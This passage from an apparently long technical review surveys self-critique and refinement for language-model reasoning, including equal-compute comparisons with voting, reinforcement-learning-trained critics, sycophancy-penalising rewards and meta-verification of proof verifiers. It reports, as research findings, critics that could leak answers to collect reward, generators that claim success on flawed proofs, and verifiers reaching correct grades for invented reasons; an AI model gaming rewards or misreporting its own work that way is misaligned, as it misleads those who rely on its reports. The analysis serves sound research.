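| MATH-500 | 55.6% | 58.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 23.0% | 24.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| AMC | 27.5% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 6.67% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 6.67% | 13.3% | 16.67% |

With the critique, the small model solved 12 more problems on MATH-500, and the larger one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved six more. The rise from 0 to 6.67% on AIME 2025 is two problems, and the small model also scored 6.67% there with a single attempt at temperature zero. Scores with the critique were higher or tied in every comparison, but the critique also makes the model write more text, and the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the critique's content from that of the extra computation.

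The paper's showcase example, a geometry problem, is also weaker than described, because the answer was 28°, the correct one, at every stage. The paper presents it as a case where the critique detected a flaw and triggered a successful correction, but the critique's equation, 124° + x + 90° = 180°, would make the angle negative, and the corrector did not use it. Another of the eight solutions to the same problem was correct after the third round and wrong after the fourth.

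The main comparison gives both methods eight starting solutions, but refinement uses far more computation. Each refined solution takes 13 calls to the model (one to solve the problem and three in each of four rounds), so the system makes 104 calls while the vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't scale the vote up to match.

### The comparison at equal compute

In a later paper, *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same number of arithmetic operations per question, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. Their new method revises a solution until a revision leaves its wording unchanged, then uses the remaining operations to write a new solution. It again chooses the final answer by majority vote.

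With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the largest budget, this hybrid only matched a plain majority vote on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, and did worse on OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, by up to 7.3 points. The vote could count about six times as many solutions because none of its budget went to revision. The hybrid's own improvement also came mostly from sampling fresh solutions, which added 3 to 6 points, while revising the initial ones added at most 2.5.

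A separate critique step did not help in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* either. The method normally finds and corrects errors in one call. Splitting that call into a critique followed by a correction lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.5 points and made no clear difference on the other tests. The earlier ablation had found a gain of 1.2 points with the same generator, so whether a separate critique helps or harms seems to depend on the rest of the procedure and on what the critique replaces within the budget.

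Bilal and colleagues calculated the net repair rate, which is the number of repaired answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of revisions. Across models and tests, this rate had a correlation of 0.76 with the hybrid's advantage over voting. The hybrid was 1.3 points better on average where the rate was above 0.25%, and voting was 8.7 points better where it was negative. However, some apparent repairs only corrected the answer's format. In two settings with a Gemma model, only about 40% of the first solutions put the answer in the required box, while nearly all revisions did. A similar effect could explain part of the small model's jump from 29.4% to 58.0% in the earlier paper, which doesn't report how often the model's answers were in a readable form.

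Revision is faster than voting because much of a revised solution repeats the old one, and the model can check repeated text in parallel instead of writing it one token at a time. On a subset of MATH-500, the hybrid and the vote were equally accurate, but the hybrid took a median of 78.5 seconds per question and the vote took 176.5 seconds. Running the vote on more parallel hardware can close that gap.

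Mirzaei ran a simpler test comparing Self-Refine with self-consistency, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Self-Refine used three rounds of critique and revision, and self-consistency drew as many samples as it could with the same number of generated tokens. Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points lower in all six combinations of model and dataset. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH-500, while self-consistency scored 92.3% and 73.0%.

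In five of the six settings, Self-Refine's accuracy exactly matched that of a single attempt at temperature zero, and in the sixth it was lower. Three rounds of criticism either changed almost nothing or spoiled as many solutions as they repaired. Counting only generated tokens also favours Self-Refine, because the count leaves out the solutions and critiques it has to reread.

In both of these equal-compute studies, the generators criticised their own solutions and had at most 9 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that untrained self-critique is a poor use of compute on short-answer problems. They don't show whether a separate critic, trained for the task, would beat resampling with the same total compute. Voting also can't be used for proofs, so refinement has fewer alternatives there.

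### When to stop

The studies used very different stopping rules, which affects both flows:

| Study | When revision stops |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | When the critic finds no error; after eight failed revisions, the loop restarts from the first solution, up to eight times |
| Wang and colleagues | After one round |
| Fan and colleagues | After one revision |
| *Refining Over Resampling* | After four rounds, whatever the critique |
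| *Adaptive Replay Refinement* | When a revision reproduces the solution exactly |
| Mirzaei, Self-Refine | After three rounds |
| Mirzaei, Reflexion | When the model judges its answer correct, or after three rounds |

A procedure with a fixed number of rounds keeps revising solutions even after they are correct. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that fix one mistake in the first round and introduce another in the third, so accuracy ends up about where it began. Accuracy can also fall, as it did when Bilal and colleagues tested a procedure that sampled each revision at random and changed its prompt from round to round. Its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew.

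Stopping revision when the model marks its own answer correct protects correct solutions only if the model can detect errors. In Mirzaei's test of Reflexion, a method that reflects on a failure and tries again, the 1.5-billion-parameter model marked all its answers correct. The revision loop therefore never ran, and f and t were both zero. Forcing the loop to run lowered accuracy at equal compute.

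Stopping at an exact repetition requires no judgment of correctness, but the repetition can come late. Bilal and colleagues also tried stopping as soon as a revision left the final answer unchanged, which freed computation for more samples. This improved accuracy by 2.2 points on OlympiadBench and 4.0 points on AIME 2025, though the AIME gain could easily be chance.

Another option is to re-examine only some problems. *ReSolve* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) samples four solutions and has a model re-examine them only if their answers disagree or one lacks a readable answer. On 130 competition problems, with two separate sets of samples, this gave 100 and 99 correct answers, compared with 91 and 92 for a vote over the same four solutions. It never turned a correct vote into a wrong answer. Checking for agreement kept f low, as a cautious critic would, because it left the answers most likely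 to be correct unchanged. But ReSolve used extra computation for re-examination, so voting over more samples might also have produced part of the gain of seven to nine problems.

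## Training a critic to give advice that works

A critic that guides revision must judge solutions correctly (discrimination) and write critiques that make the next attempt more likely to be correct (helpfulness). In the accuracy formula for a round of revision, discrimination determines how often the critic flags correct and wrong solutions, while helpfulness mainly determines how often the generator repairs a flagged error.

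A critic can judge solutions correctly without giving useful advice, and vice versa. Suppose a critic responds to Tim's $42 solution with only "The answer is wrong." The verdict is correct, but it doesn't point out that the generator misread the price of Hulu and Disney Plus, so the generator may repeat the mistake. Another critic might reject every solution to the problem and add "Each service costs $10." This would help with the $42 solution, but the verdict carries no information because it is always the same, and the objection could lead the generator to change a correct answer of $34.

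### Learning from damaged equations

Early work trained critics on errors that researchers had introduced deliberately. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) used a generator to turn word problems into equations. To train the critic, they altered correct equations by rule and recorded the type of error: a wrong number, a wrong operator or a missing operator. The 220-million-parameter critic learned to read a problem and an equation and output feedback in a fixed form, such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect".

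On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, a generator of the same size wrote the right equation 34.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% with REFINER. It still reached 39.8% without the critic at test time, so nearly half of the gain came from training on feedback. The small critic also helped GPT-3.5, a much larger model that had no extra training, raising its accuracy on GSM8K from 63.5% to 66.2%. GPT-3.5 reached 63.8% when it criticised itself using Self-Refine.

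The critic's mistakes limited these gains. When Paul and colleagues replaced its feedback with feedback based on the correct equation, the small generator reached 66.0% on SVAMP. The trained critic gave the right feedback in about 70% of cases and struggled with equations that contained several errors. Fixed error types also don't suit long solutions, where the mistake may be a misreading or an unjustified inference.

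### Rewarding a critique for the revision that follows

A newer approach lets the critic write freely and judges each critique by its result. The generator revises its solution using the critique, and a program checks the revision:

reward of a critique = 1 if the revision is correct, 0 if it is wrong

No one has to write example critiques or define what makes a critique good. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of Tim's $42 solution, and only the one that explains the price of each service leads the generator to the correct answer, $34. GRPO then makes that critique more probable and the other three less probable, while the generator stays fixed.

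The reward is noisy because the generator may happen to correct its answer after a useless critique or make a mistake after a good one. Computing it also requires a way to check revisions. For tasks without an answer key, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques according to preferences between the refined responses. Its estimates of each critique's usefulness are inaccurate, and improving them would require more preference judgments.

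*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the reward to programming, where unit tests replace the answer key. Its method, CTRL, starts the generator and the critic from the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder. In the first stage, the critic writes critiques using hints from the test results, such as an input on which the program fails, and then learns by supervised training to write them without the hints. The second stage uses GRPO on 18,820 problems, with eight critiques of each solution.

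The results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, show the two abilities moving separately. Repaired and spoiled solutions are shares of all solutions, and the F1 score averages the critic's performance at recognising correct and wrong programs:

| Critic | Accuracy | Repaired | Spoiled | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | none | none | none |
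| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 61.2 |
| After supervised training | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 68.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 69.1 |

Supervised training improved the critic's verdicts but not the accuracy of the revised solutions, because the additional wrong solutions fixed were offset by additional correct ones spoiled. Reinforcement learning barely changed the F1 score but increased the gain from revision from 0.5 to 3.9 points. After five rounds of critique and revision, accuracy was 16.2% with the trained critic and 9.2% with the untrained one. The paper's headline improvement of 106% is the relative increase from 7.9% to 16.2%, a gain of 8.4 points.

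### One reward for the verdict and another for the advice

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found a similar gap in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2025 solutions from 51.8% to 80.6%, but so few solutions were right that a critic rejecting all of them would have scored about 86%. Accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, and the generator's first attempts had already scored 14.4%. The critic often pointed to an error without saying how to correct it.

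RefCritic's answer is to add two rewards:

total reward = verdict reward + λ × refinement reward

The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The refinement reward applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. The generator then writes eight revisions, and the reward is the fraction that are correct. If the critic rejects Tim's $42 solution and three of the eight revisions reach $34, the critic earns 1 + 3/8 = 1.375 with λ set to 1. It might earn only 1 if it just writes "The answer is wrong", and it earns 0 if it approves the solution. Using eight revisions makes the reward less dependent on luck than CTRL's single revision.

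Revisions are expensive to generate, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with the verdict reward alone and then for 300 steps with both. They drew the training data from about 120,000 problems. An ablation, which continued with the verdict reward alone, shows how much the refinement reward added. The figures are the generator's accuracy after one revision:

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
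|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised training | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Then both rewards instead | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The refinement reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the verdict reward accounted for most of the total gain. With a second critic, which started from a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the refinement stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two tests.

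Judging a solution and giving advice on it are distinct abilities, but rewarding a critic for correct verdicts can also improve its advice. This is plausibly because the critic has to check a solution closely to judge it well, and then has specific feedback to give the generator. The Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during reinforcement learning. It also became better at locating errors, although it had no step labels. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the original model.

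### Verdicts first, then advice

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined what happens when a critic's reward depends only on the generator's answers. In preliminary experiments on GSM8K with 3-billion-parameter models, they tried three such rewards:

- 1 if the revision is correct, and 0 otherwise
- the score of the revision minus the score of the first solution
- 1 for repairing a wrong solution, 0.2 for leaving a correct one correct, and 0 if the revision is wrong

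The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it spoiled fewer correct solutions but repaired few wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so it repaired more and spoiled more. In each case the critic got better at judging either correct or wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because none of the rewards depends on the critic's verdict.

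The third reward also encourages the critic to flag too many solutions. Suppose that revision repairs 40% of flagged wrong solutions and spoils half of flagged correct ones. Flagging a wrong solution then raises the reward by 0.4 on average, while flagging a correct one lowers it by only 0.1, half of the 0.2. If q is the probability that a solution is correct, flagging it raises the expected reward whenever 0.4(1 − q) is greater than 0.1q, or q is below 80%. To maximise accuracy, the critic should flag a solution only when q is below about 44%, because spoiling a correct solution lowers accuracy as much as repairing a wrong one raises it.

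The first two rewards don't have this flaw. They also favour the same critiques as each other, because the first solution's score is fixed before the critic writes. Their weakness is probably that a critic can easily score well by approving everything. The generator's first attempts were right about 66% of the time, so a critic that always approved would earn the first reward on about 66% of problems.

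Critique-RL deals with this by training in two stages of 500 steps each. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and its advice has no effect on the reward. In the second, the reward is

1 if the revision is correct + β × (1 if the verdict is correct)

where β sets the weight of the verdict. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic also helps preserve its discrimination. The critic and the generator start from the same base model, and the generator has first learned to revise solutions in response to critiques.

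The comparison on MATH includes a critic trained by supervision on critiques that had led to correct revisions, and the researchers' own run of CTRL, which rewards only the revision. "Verdicts" is the share of solutions that the critic judged correctly:

| Critic | 3B accuracy | 3B verdicts | 7B accuracy | 7B verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | none | 45.7% | none |
| Supervised training | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
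| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

At 7 billion parameters, a critic trained with Critique-RL improved accuracy by 12.7 points over no critic and by 6.6 points over a critic trained with supervised learning. The 6.6-point gain is the better measure of the method, because the generator gets a second attempt with either critic. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy was 63.4% without a critic, 59.5% with the supervised critic, and 65.8% with the Critique-RL critic.

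The 3-billion-parameter Critique-RL critic judged solutions 13.5 points more accurately than CTRL's, but the generator's final accuracy was only 2.5 points higher. A generator can still fail to fix a solution that the critic correctly judges to be wrong.

The smaller critic's accuracy fell from 48.6% when parts of its training were left out. It was 45.9% without the second stage and 47.6% without the first. When the second stage kept only the revision reward, accuracy was 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. The critic evidently needs both rewards. The evidence for teaching verdicts first is weaker, because skipping that stage and using the combined reward from the start lowered accuracy by only one point and probably involved less training.

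### When the generator should not give way

The outcome of a critique also depends on how the generator responds to it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the model that receives criticism, not the critic, and tested it on science questions. The criticism came from templates that challenged the first answer, asked the model to verify it or expressed support, without revealing the correct answer. The reward depends on whether the answer was right before and after the criticism:

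| First answer | Answer after criticism | Name of the case | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

A reward for the final answer alone would treat correcting a wrong answer the same as keeping a right one, and abandoning a right answer (sycophancy) the same as staying wrong. Xu and colleagues give the largest weights to correction and sycophancy because in these cases criticism changes the outcome. Keeping a right answer earns less than correcting a wrong one because it is weaker evidence of how well the model uses criticism. Staying wrong gets only a small penalty because the question may be too hard, and a large penalty would encourage the model to change its answers blindly.

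With these weights, the reward is 1.6 lower for abandoning a right answer than for keeping it, and 1.1 higher for correcting a wrong answer than for leaving it wrong. The weights therefore favour keeping an answer when it is uncertain whether the answer is right. Critique-RL's aggressive reward favoured changing it, because the corresponding differences were 0.2 for right answers and 1.0 for wrong ones.

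Before training, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 45.4% accuracy after criticism on three science tests. After training, it averaged 45.0% with a reward for the final answer only, 50.1% with the four-case reward, and 51.2% once the researchers adjusted the weights. The adjustment cut the share of questions on which the model abandoned a right answer from 3.3% to 2.2%. Other changes raised accuracy to 55.6%, including 2.6 points from a separate model that chose the final answer. Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1% of questions, but at 0.4 corrections fell sharply and sycophancy rose.

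### Training without a stronger teacher, and with human critiques

RefCritic's first critiques came from a larger model, but the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques. Without help, the model tended to approve flawed solutions, so the method, SCRIT, first shows it a correct reference solution. The model analyses the reference, criticises another solution step by step and writes a corrected version. It then checks the correction, and SCRIT discards the critique if the correction fails. About 51% of 665,000 solutions yielded a usable critique, and the model trained on a balanced set of 170,000 of these critiques without seeing the references.

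After training with SCRIT, the model corrected 50.0% of deliberately chosen wrong solutions, up from 39.7%, averaged over mathematics and science tests. Its F1 for locating errors, which also required a valid correction, rose from 37.8 to 45.0. On its own solutions, average accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, with nearly all of the gain coming from science questions. On MATH it fell from 83.6% to 82.5%. SCRIT thus made the model better at correcting other models' mistakes but hardly improved how well it corrected its own mathematics. The method also depends on reference solutions from seven models, although no stronger model wrote the critiques.

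The SCRIT experiments also tested an approach derived from REFINER's, in which a language model inserts errors into correct solutions and the critic learns to find them. The untrained model's average correction accuracy was about 53%. Training on the full set of inserted errors lowered it to 49.0%, while training on real errors with the reference method raised it to 58.3%. The inserted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and confused variables, so they did not prepare the critic well for the mistakes that models really make.

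People can supply what automatic rewards miss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed critics that compare two responses and choose the better one. As with yes-or-no verdicts, a reward for the choice alone can reinforce a lucky guess backed by a worthless critique. They had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. A strong language model turned these critiques into lists of key points, and a helper model learned from the lists to write key points for the other pairs. A verifier then labels each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated in the critic's text. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is

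q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

In a comparison of Tim's $34 and $42 solutions, the points might be the price of each service, the $16 total after the discount and the final saving. A critique that covers the first, omits the second and misstates the third scores 2/5, or 0.4. The critic's reward is 0 for choosing the worse response and 1 + λq for choosing the better one, so a lucky guess gets a smaller reward than a correct choice backed by sound reasons.

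A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic averaged 65.9% accuracy on seven benchmarks when the reward covered only the choice and 69.2% with EnGRICH. In a 12-billion-parameter version, removing the key-point reward raised the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. These benchmarks mostly cover general assistance and writing, so the results are only indirect evidence about mathematics.

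### Does the critic give away the answer?

A critic rewarded for successful revisions can get the reward by giving the answer instead of advice. "The answer is $34" would get the same reward as an explanation of the misreading if the generator copied the answer. Giving away the answer is especially easy in mathematics, where it may be two digits long. In programming, the critic would have to write out the program, so this objection is weaker for CTRL than for RefCritic or Critique-RL.

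The safeguards against giving away solutions are partial. CTRL's prompt tells the critic not to provide direct solutions, but one of its published critiques recommends a particular data structure and explains step by step how to use it, leaving the generator only to write the code. Revised programs also resembled the originals less with the trained critic than with self-critique (0.31 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests that the trained critic often prompted a new solution instead of a repair. RefCritic removes critiques that might leak the solution from its supervised training data, but the refinement reward could still teach the critic to leak solutions later. Neither paper measures how often the trained critic gave away an answer.

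If the gain comes from leaked answers, the critic has solved the problem itself, and asking it directly might work as well. That may not matter to a user with a new problem, since a leaked correct answer is still correct. Researchers could test for leaks by having the trained critic solve the same problems alone, or by deleting final answers from its critiques and measuring how much of the gain remains. A bare answer isn't always effective, since the generator in the Critique-GRPO experiment almost never adopted one, but reinforcement learning would favour whatever form of leak the generator does adopt. SCRIT's results also can't show whether gains come from advice or leaked answers, because its critic writes the corrected solution itself.

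### Advice for a different generator

A critic trained with one generator may learn what that generator needs to hear and be less useful to others. CTRL and Critique-RL tested this by pairing the trained critics with new generators for one revision. The comparison critic in the table is GPT-4o itself for CTRL and the supervised critic for Critique-RL:

| Method and test | New generator | No critic | Comparison critic | Trained critic |
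|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, CodeContests | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 21.0% | 23.0% |
| CTRL, LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 32.3% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Critique-RL, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Critique-RL, MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.6% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

CTRL's critic helped GPT-4o on CodeContests. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, it did worse than both GPT-4o's own critiques and the same critic before training, which reached 35.4%. On average across three programming tests, it beat GPT-4o's own critiques by only about a third of a point after one round and by 1.7 points after five.

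The 7-billion-parameter Critique-RL critic improved both stronger generators, but only by about six and ten problems on MATH-500. Stronger generators make fewer errors to begin with, so the share of errors removed is a fairer measure. The critic removed about 23% of errors on MATH with the generator it trained with, compared with 13% for the reasoning model and 6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Some of this decline may be because the stronger generators' errors are harder to fix, or because the original generator had learned to follow critiques.

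A critic's ability to judge solutions seems to transfer to other models better than its ability to give helpful advice. The same critic judged 89.2% of the 72-billion-parameter model's solutions correctly, compared with the 79% it would have got by approving everything. RefCritic's verdicts also helped QwQ-32B, a stronger model. When RefCritic's 14-billion-parameter critic filtered QwQ-32B's 32 solutions before a vote, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 1.5 points higher than with the vote alone. That test used only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether RefCritic's advice would help QwQ-32B.

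EnGRICH provides some evidence that advice can transfer too. Li and colleagues gave its critiques to two larger models that were not involved in its training, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, and asked them to revise responses. On MATH-500 and two other tests, both models improved more with these critiques than with critiques from critics trained by other methods.

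## Checking the critique itself: the case of proofs

Rewarding a critic for successful revisions requires a way to check whether a revision succeeded. Most proof problems have no final answer that a program can match, so a person or a model has to read the proof. If a model reads the proof, its account of the errors needs checking too.

Even when a proof problem has a final answer, checking only that answer can miss the main difficulty. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) reprints a model's solution to the problem of finding every polynomial with real coefficients that turns repunits (1, 11, 111 and so on) into repunits. One example is 9x² + 2x, which turns 1 into 11 and 11 into 1111. The model gives the correct family of polynomials, then asserts that no others exist because there are infinitely many repunits. That doesn't follow, and ruling out other polynomials is the hard part of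 the problem. A program that compares only final answers would accept this solution.

### The right grade for invented reasons

Suppose experts grade the repunit proof 0, and a verifier earns a reward for giving the same grade. It would earn the full reward whether its critique correctly notes that the proof never rules out other polynomials or falsely claims that 9x² + 2x doesn't turn 1 into a repunit. But a generator that followed the false critique would change the correct half of its proof and leave the gap.

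Earlier work found the opposite failure, in which a model detects a flaw but doesn't state it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied this mainly with summaries of stories and articles. They trained each model to write answers, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. They found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with judgments as models got larger, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws they don't state. The models also learned to judge whether a given critique was valid, an early form of meta-verification.

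### A second check on the verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built meta-verification into the training of a proof verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

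The verifier reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It summarises the issues it finds and ends with a grade s'. If the experts' grade is s, then

score reward = 1 − |s' − s|

The reward is 1 for the right grade, 0.5 for a grade one level off, and 0 for grading a worthless proof as perfect. A separate format reward is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. Neither reward depends on whether the issues the critique raises are real.

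To fill this gap, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses. They gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the issues existed and justified the grade. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades, then multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

verifier's reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification score

If the scores are multiplied, the verifier gets no reward for its false objection to 9x² + 2x when the meta-verifier marks the objection as false, even though the grade of 0 is right. If they were added, the verifier would still get some reward for the grade.

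The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, so some of the gain may reflect what the meta-verifier tends to score highly. Expert grades of the later analyses would be stronger evidence of improvement.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

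Shao and colleagues then trained a generator, starting from the verifier's weights. When they prompted a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis in the verifier's format, ending with its own grade s'. The verifier grades the proof s, and meta-verification gives the analysis a score m. If the format is right,

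generator's reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s' − s|) × m

Suppose the generator writes the flawed repunit proof, and the verifier grades it 0. If the generator admits the gap and gives itself 0, with a sound analysis, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 × m = 0. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Highest possible reward |
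|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A correct proof always receives a higher reward than an admission of failure, so the generator has no incentive to fail on purpose. The formula also gives GRPO a signal when every proof in a group fails. If one of four failed proofs comes with an accurate admission, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and that response has an advantage of 0.18. The signal is crude, though, because the update also makes the text of the flawed proof more probable.

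The reward has two other limits. First, it favours claiming the most likely grade over expressing doubt. Suppose a generator estimates that its proof is 60% likely to deserve 1 and 40% likely to deserve 0. With m equal to 1, a self-assessment that claims 1 earns 0.144 on average, compared with 0.12 for claiming 0.5 and 0.096 for claiming 0. Second, an honest assessment earns the most only when the verifier is right. A generator that reports a real gap the verifier has missed earns 0.76 instead of 1.

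### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples that contain them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in four steps:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the model writes m meta-verification assessments (m is a count here). The analysis is valid if most of them confirm it.
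3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis reports a valid issue, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to experts or out of the data.

Both kinds of check are necessary. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw, eight independent analyses have an 83% chance of finding it at least once, and 64 are almost certain to. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, 64 analyses have a 96% chance of producing at least one false objection. Without meta-verification to remove these objections, nearly every sound proof would look flawed.

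The calculation assumes that the analyses err independently. If the verifier overlooks a flaw for the same reason every time, the proof gets a label of 1, and the verifier then learns to accept similar flaws. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

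### Contest results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the final generator also verified its own proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported issues. From each pair, it wrote one revised proof. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

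Math experts graded the best proof of each contest problem. The system solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam Competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Shao and colleagues report that every problem the system fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and that on the others it typically identified real issues in its own proof.

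DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier graded the other two tests. In one, the generator outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school mathematics league. This comparison favours the generator because, unlike the other two models, it was trained to score well with that verifier. In the other test, repeated self-revision improved proofs of problems shortlisted for IMO 2024.

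The expert grades show that a generator trained with a language-model verifier can write valid olympiad proofs. Shao and colleagues report no generator trained without meta-verification, so the grades don't show how much it contributed.

### Grading critics on their reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verifiers reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, separating fatal errors from those a small correction could fix. The verifiers had to give a verdict and explain it without seeing the experts' notes. A meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each explanation with those notes.

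The balanced score in the table is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. Some of the results were:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with sound reasons | Balanced score, verdict only | Balanced score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
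| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

The best balanced score fell from 76.0 to 65.1 when scoring considered the reasons as well as the verdicts. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had inadequate reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always gave sound reasons when it rejected a flawed proof, but it accepted 62% of the flawed proofs. Using its verdicts as training rewards would reinforce many invalid arguments.

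These rates would probably be better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which repeated verdicts by another model had disagreed. The test also shows how much easier it is to check reasons against a known analysis: gpt-oss-120b missed most of the flawed proofs as a verifier but agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time as a meta-verifier with the experts' notes. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier had no such notes, so the 96.7% is weak evidence of its reliability.

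A model that writes proofs well may not check them well. On 31 doctoral-level problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, a model's score for writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its ability to reject flawed ones, but only 0.21 with its balanced score for checking. Strong generators could be too strict. In the full test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

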